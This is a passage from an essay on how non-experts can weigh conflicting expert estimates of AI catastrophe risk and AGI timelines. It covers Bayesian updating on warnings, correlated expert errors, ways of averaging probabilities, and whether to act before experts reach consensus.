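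Averaging experts' estimates can count some opinions twice, and Hinton's case may be an example. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* gives his "independent personal assessment" of the chance that AI kills everyone as more than 50%, while Axios gives his estimate as 10 to 20%. He probably reached the lower figure by allowing for colleagues who are less worried than he is. If so, a layperson who averaged that figure with LeCun's estimate would count the sceptics twice.

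### Which experts?

In *Is my view contrarian?* (2014), Muehlhauser asks whether his view that AGI's long-term effects would most likely be extremely bad goes against expert opinion. He reports that he couldn't tell, because he couldn't say who the relevant experts were. He compares this with the question of whether his atheism goes against expert opinion, which depends on which group one asks. Most scholars who specialise in arguments about God believe in God, though most of them believed before they studied the arguments, while most philosophers and physicists are atheists.

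For AGI, he first considered AI researchers, who he thought knew a great deal about current methods but mostly had not read or thought much about long-term effects. The alternative was to ask people who had studied those effects, including himself. They knew the arguments but had no special record of predicting anything, and they might have entered the field because they were already worried. One reader explicitly compared them to theologians. Another replied that parents teach children to believe in God long before the children hear any arguments, whereas nobody raises a child to fear badly designed AI. A further reply mentioned the Terminator films.

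Even two similar groups can give different answers. Muehlhauser cites polls at two conferences on the foundations of quantum physics. At the first, in 2011, 42% of those who answered expected a useful quantum computer in 10 to 25 years, and nobody chose 50 to 100 years. At the second, two years later, 22% chose 10 to 25 years and 21% chose 50 to 100.

Muehlhauser also considered Nick Beckstead's proposal to ask what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence. Their trustworthiness must rest on signs that many people would accept, such as success in a competitive field that rewards good predictions. This avoids having to choose one profession. But the coalition has not seen the evidence, so you must imagine its reaction, and it is easy to imagine sensible people agreeing with you. Muehlhauser himself looks for an obvious, trustworthy group of experts and,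 if he can't find one, stays very unsure how unusual his view is.

The main objection to this approach is that it gives no answer where a layperson most needs one. If she chooses a group anyway, her choice may determine her conclusion. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about twelve times higher among specialists in existential risk than among superforecasters. She can at least choose the group before she looks at its answer, and check that she would still accept her reason for choosing it if the answer had been the opposite.

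The choice of whom to trust also affects when one should expect AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups: the heads of AI companies, AI researchers, users of Metaculus, the tournament's superforecasters, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record who have followed AI closely. The date by which each group gave a 25% chance of AGI ranged from 2026 for the company heads to 2047 for the superforecasters. Some of that spread comes from different definitions, and some from the age of the forecasts, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out. Because each group has weaknesses, 80,000 Hours gives some weight to all five. Its conclusion, which is vague but a fair summary of such different groups, is that experts regard AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, though many expect it much later.

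### Judging the arguments yourself

Yudkowsky and Soares instead tell readers to compare the arguments on both sides, including their own, and say that the quality of argument "mostly speaks for itself". They treat the question of why experts disagree as an afterthought. A reader who follows this advice does not have to decide which group of experts to rely on and cannot count the same opinion twice.

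*No Trespassing!* calls settling the issue for oneself "extremely unpromising", because experts' training gives them a significant advantage. In climate science, for example, a layperson in 1900 who compared Arrhenius's long calculation with Ångström's simple experiment might well have wrongly preferred the experiment. A reader of Yudkowsky and Soares has also just heard one side at length from two practised advocates, so she should expect to find that side more convincing.

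This objection assumes that the experts have an advantage. They clearly have one in understanding how neural networks learn, but nobody has shown that they have one in predicting what a superintelligent machine would do. A layperson therefore loses less by relying on her own judgement about risk than by relying on it about timing. But she may be as badly placed to judge risk as the experts are.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that an expert's opinion is a weak reason to believe something, because experts in general are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. The surveys of AI researchers give him some support, since a change of wording moved the forecast dates by decades. But people can share a bias and still differ greatly in knowledge. In the 2022 tournament, members of the public did far worse than either experts or superforecasters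 on the questions that organisers could score.

A layperson can also check some parts of an argument herself and ask experts about the rest. She needs no training in machine learning to notice that a survey asked about dates while the headline was about threats, or that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. She does need help with technical premises, such as whether current models can tell when someone is testing them. For Bengio's four statements, she could ask AI researchers how soon superhuman AI might be affordable, ask security and public-health specialists how well existing defences would hold, and multiply the probabilities herself. The result would still be rough, but each expert's estimate would be about a subject that expert knows.

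### What a warning is worth

An expert's opinion is a piece of evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how far it should move someone who hears it:

new odds = old odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not).

Suppose a layperson thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then hears a researcher's warning, and she judges that he would be twice as likely to give it if the danger were real. The new odds are 2 to 19, so her probability should be

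2/21 ≈ 9.5%.

The warning nearly doubles her estimate, but she should still think that the danger is probably not real.

A non-expert should weigh a researcher's warning by how much more likely he would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not, rather than by how eminent or alarmed he is. If he would have given the same warning either way, that ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from it. She therefore learns more from a warning by a former sceptic, such as Bengio, than from a lifelong pessimist repeating one.

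She also has to count the researchers who don't give warnings. Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of speaking up if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it is not. His silence then has a 20% chance if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it is not, so it should lower her estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to about 1.7%. Journalists report warnings but seldom report silence, so someone who adjusts only to the news will become steadily more worried even if warnings are no more common than she should have expected.

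Nobody can measure these ratios for superintelligence, because that would take a long list of similar warnings, some right and some wrong. The calculation is more useful as a check on one's own reasoning. Someone who moves from 5% to 50% after reading one resignation letter is treating the letter as 19 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and she can ask whether she believes that.

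### A hundred experts who think alike

If one such warning doubles the odds, ten independent warnings multiply them by 1,024 and raise a 5% estimate to about 98%. Most people would rightly reject that result, because the ten researchers have probably influenced one another.

Goldman gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers can be exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but hearing from them adds nothing. He proves this with Bayes' rule. Once a novice knows what X believes, learning that Y agrees multiplies the odds by

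P(Y agrees with X if X is right) / P(Y agrees with X if X is wrong).

If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. This holds even if Y follows X only 40% of the time. Y's agreement adds evidence only if he would sometimes have caught X's mistakes, for instance because he ran a separate experiment or looked hard for objections. Goldman therefore would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

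Most experts are neither followers of a guru nor fully independent. Suppose that n experts each estimate a number, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts count as 2.7 independent ones and a hundred count as about 3.3. However many more people someone asks, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 3.33 in this case. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. A later note on their result has the title *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991).

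The correlation that matters is between the experts' errors rather than their answers. Astronomers all give the same date for an eclipse because they are right, so their agreement is no reason to distrust them. AI researchers may make the same mistakes because they read the same papers and watch the same test scores, and many safety researchers learned the subject from the same few writers. Nobody can measure the correlation between their errors about extinction or the date of AGI without knowing the right answers, so 0.3 is only an illustration. But most groups of forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI, which suggests that the true correlation is well above zero.

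If the correlation between researchers' errors is anywhere near 0.3, asking more people of the same kind adds almost no accuracy. Grace's survey of 2,778 researchers would be hardly more accurate than her earlier one of 352. A layperson would learn more by consulting a few people with different training and friends, such as a biologist, a computer-security specialist and a superforecaster, provided each knows something relevant.

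De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, work out how to use several sources when the correlation between them is completely unknown. They consider someone who wants the best result she can guarantee, even under the worst possible correlation. If the world can be in only two states and she has only two possible actions, her best strategy is to use a single source and ignore the others. For more complicated decisions, she should combine several sources, but only up to a limit that depends on the decision. This advice is for someone extremely cautious. A layperson willing to assume that the experts' errors are not correlated in the worst possible way can still benefit from a second opinion.

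### Averaging 0.5% and 20%

Suppose a layperson has found two experts whom she trusts equally. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% and the other at 20%. The obvious compromise is the arithmetic mean:

(0.5% + 20%) / 2 = 10.25%.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The two probabilities correspond to odds of about 0.005 and exactly 0.25. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives about 0.035, which is a probability of

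0.035 / 1.035 ≈ 3.4%.

The first answer is three times the second, and neither rule is right in every case. The arithmetic mean is correct if she thinks exactly one expert understands the problem but has no idea which. The risk then has a 50% chance of being 0.5% and a 50% chance of being 20%, which comes to 10.25%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* poses the problem in this form, with experts who say 1% and 10%.

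The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if both experts have considered the same arguments and each has made some mistakes in weighing them. If a typical mistake multiplies or divides the odds by some factor, taking their geometric mean lets the mistakes cancel. On forecasting questions with known answers, the geometric mean has usually done slightly better than the arithmetic mean. But those questions were mostly about near-term events, and forecasters could learn from the results.

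The geometric mean is also very sensitive to confident experts. If the first expert had said 0.005% instead of 0.5%, the arithmetic mean would barely have changed, at 10.0%, but the geometric mean would have dropped to about 0.35%. That would be reasonable if she had strong evidence for the lower figure, but nobody has shown that they can tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.005% one on AI risk. If a layperson read LeCun's "practically zero" as exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever everyone else thought.

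For AI risk, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. The sceptics and the worried experts in the eight-week collaboration began with different beliefs about how the world works, and weeks of discussion hardly changed their views, so their forecasts look more like the results of two rival models than two noisy estimates from the same evidence. The arithmetic mean's weakness is that nearly all of the 10.25% comes from the more worried expert. If the layperson had consulted three more sceptics who also said 0.5%, the mean would have been 4.4%, so her choice of experts can matter as much as her choice of formula.

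Sometimes no average of the experts' estimates is right. Suppose two experts both started at 5%, and each then found independent evidence that raised her estimate to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 4.75, so someone who had both should multiply the original odds by 4.75 twice. That gives about 54%, far above either expert's estimate. If the two had found the same evidence, the answer would still be 20%. A layperson who sees only the two estimates can't tell these cases apart, so she should ask the experts what evidence they used.

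### Acting before the experts agree

People have to decide what to do about AI while the experts still disagree. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding an aeroplane when 30% of experts say it will explode and 70% say it won't. A passenger would be foolish to ignore the warning because the experts disagree. Even if she thought there was only a 10% chance that the pessimists were right, she would wait for another plane.

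80,000 Hours uses the example to argue that people should take the possibility of AGI arriving soon seriously, but the same reasoning applies to catastrophe. The example is persuasive partly because waiting for another plane costs so little. In general, if a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than

C / L.

For the passenger, C is a few hours and L is her life, so even a tiny probability justifies the precaution. Precautions against AI range from testing new models, which is fairly cheap, to halting their development, which could delay new medicines and might be impossible to enforce. The choice between averages of 3.4% and 10.25% matters only for measures that become worth taking at a risk somewhere between those figures. A measure worth taking at a risk of 1% is justified under either average.

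Karnofsky gives three reasons not to wait for a consensus before acting. The first is that there may not be time. He feared transformative AI could arrive like a slower, more serious version of the COVID-19 pandemic, with the evidence available early but in a form institutions were not used to handling.

His second reason is that taking an idea seriously is a good way to find out what is wrong with it. He cites Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues had asked AI researchers and economists for objections, but could not yet state their case clearly enough for anyone to refute it. They then wrote detailed reports and paid outside experts to review them. He argued that if the best critics still thought the idea too silly to discuss, they would engage with it only once it had become influential. Critics have engaged more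 since 2021. His reason is a good one for publishing an argument and funding research on it, but a poor one for passing laws, because a law based on a mistake can do harm before anyone finds the mistake.

Karnofsky's third reason is that always requiring consensus would rule out too much. He had earlier helped to run GiveWell, which recommends charities and looks for strong evidence such as randomised trials. Critics told him that some of the best ways to do good would never meet that standard, and he came to agree. He argues that someone who always waits for consensus will never be among the first to act on an important problem. He accepts that acting without it brings "some risk of self-delusion and insularity".

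A lower standard of evidence also lets in more false alarms, which can do harm. Suppose ten of every thousand alarming theories are true. A lenient standard accepts 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, so people act on 9 real dangers and 198 imaginary ones. A strict standard accepts half of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, so people act on 5 real dangers and about 10 imaginary ones. The lenient standard therefore catches four more real dangers but adds 188 false alarms. It is better only if catching a real danger does more than 47 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. For a danger to all of humanity, this is clearly true if a false alarm only wastes a research grant. It is much less clear if each false alarm means abandoning a valuable technology, or if repeated false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings.

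Acting on a false alarm can also create a new danger. The mistaken fear that Germany was close to building an atomic bomb helped give the world nuclear weapons. Simon and Vasco similarly worry that forecasts that AGI is near may lead governments and companies to race to build it first and spend less on safety. But they thought Karnofsky's forecast was more likely to slow such a race than to speed it up, because Metaculus users expected AGI even sooner.

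Karnofsky says the lack of consensus is a good reason to search hard for flaws in his conclusions before accepting them, but he objects to people who dismiss them for that reason alone. The standard of evidence can also be higher for more burdensome actions. A government could reasonably require companies to report dangerous incidents because a respectable minority of experts is worried, and still want much stronger evidence before banning a whole line of research.

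Waiting for a consensus makes sense only if one is likely to form in time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, even one of the most informative discoveries possible by 2030 would barely have narrowed the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert. A government that waits for experts to agree about the risk may therefore still be waiting after companies have decided what to build.
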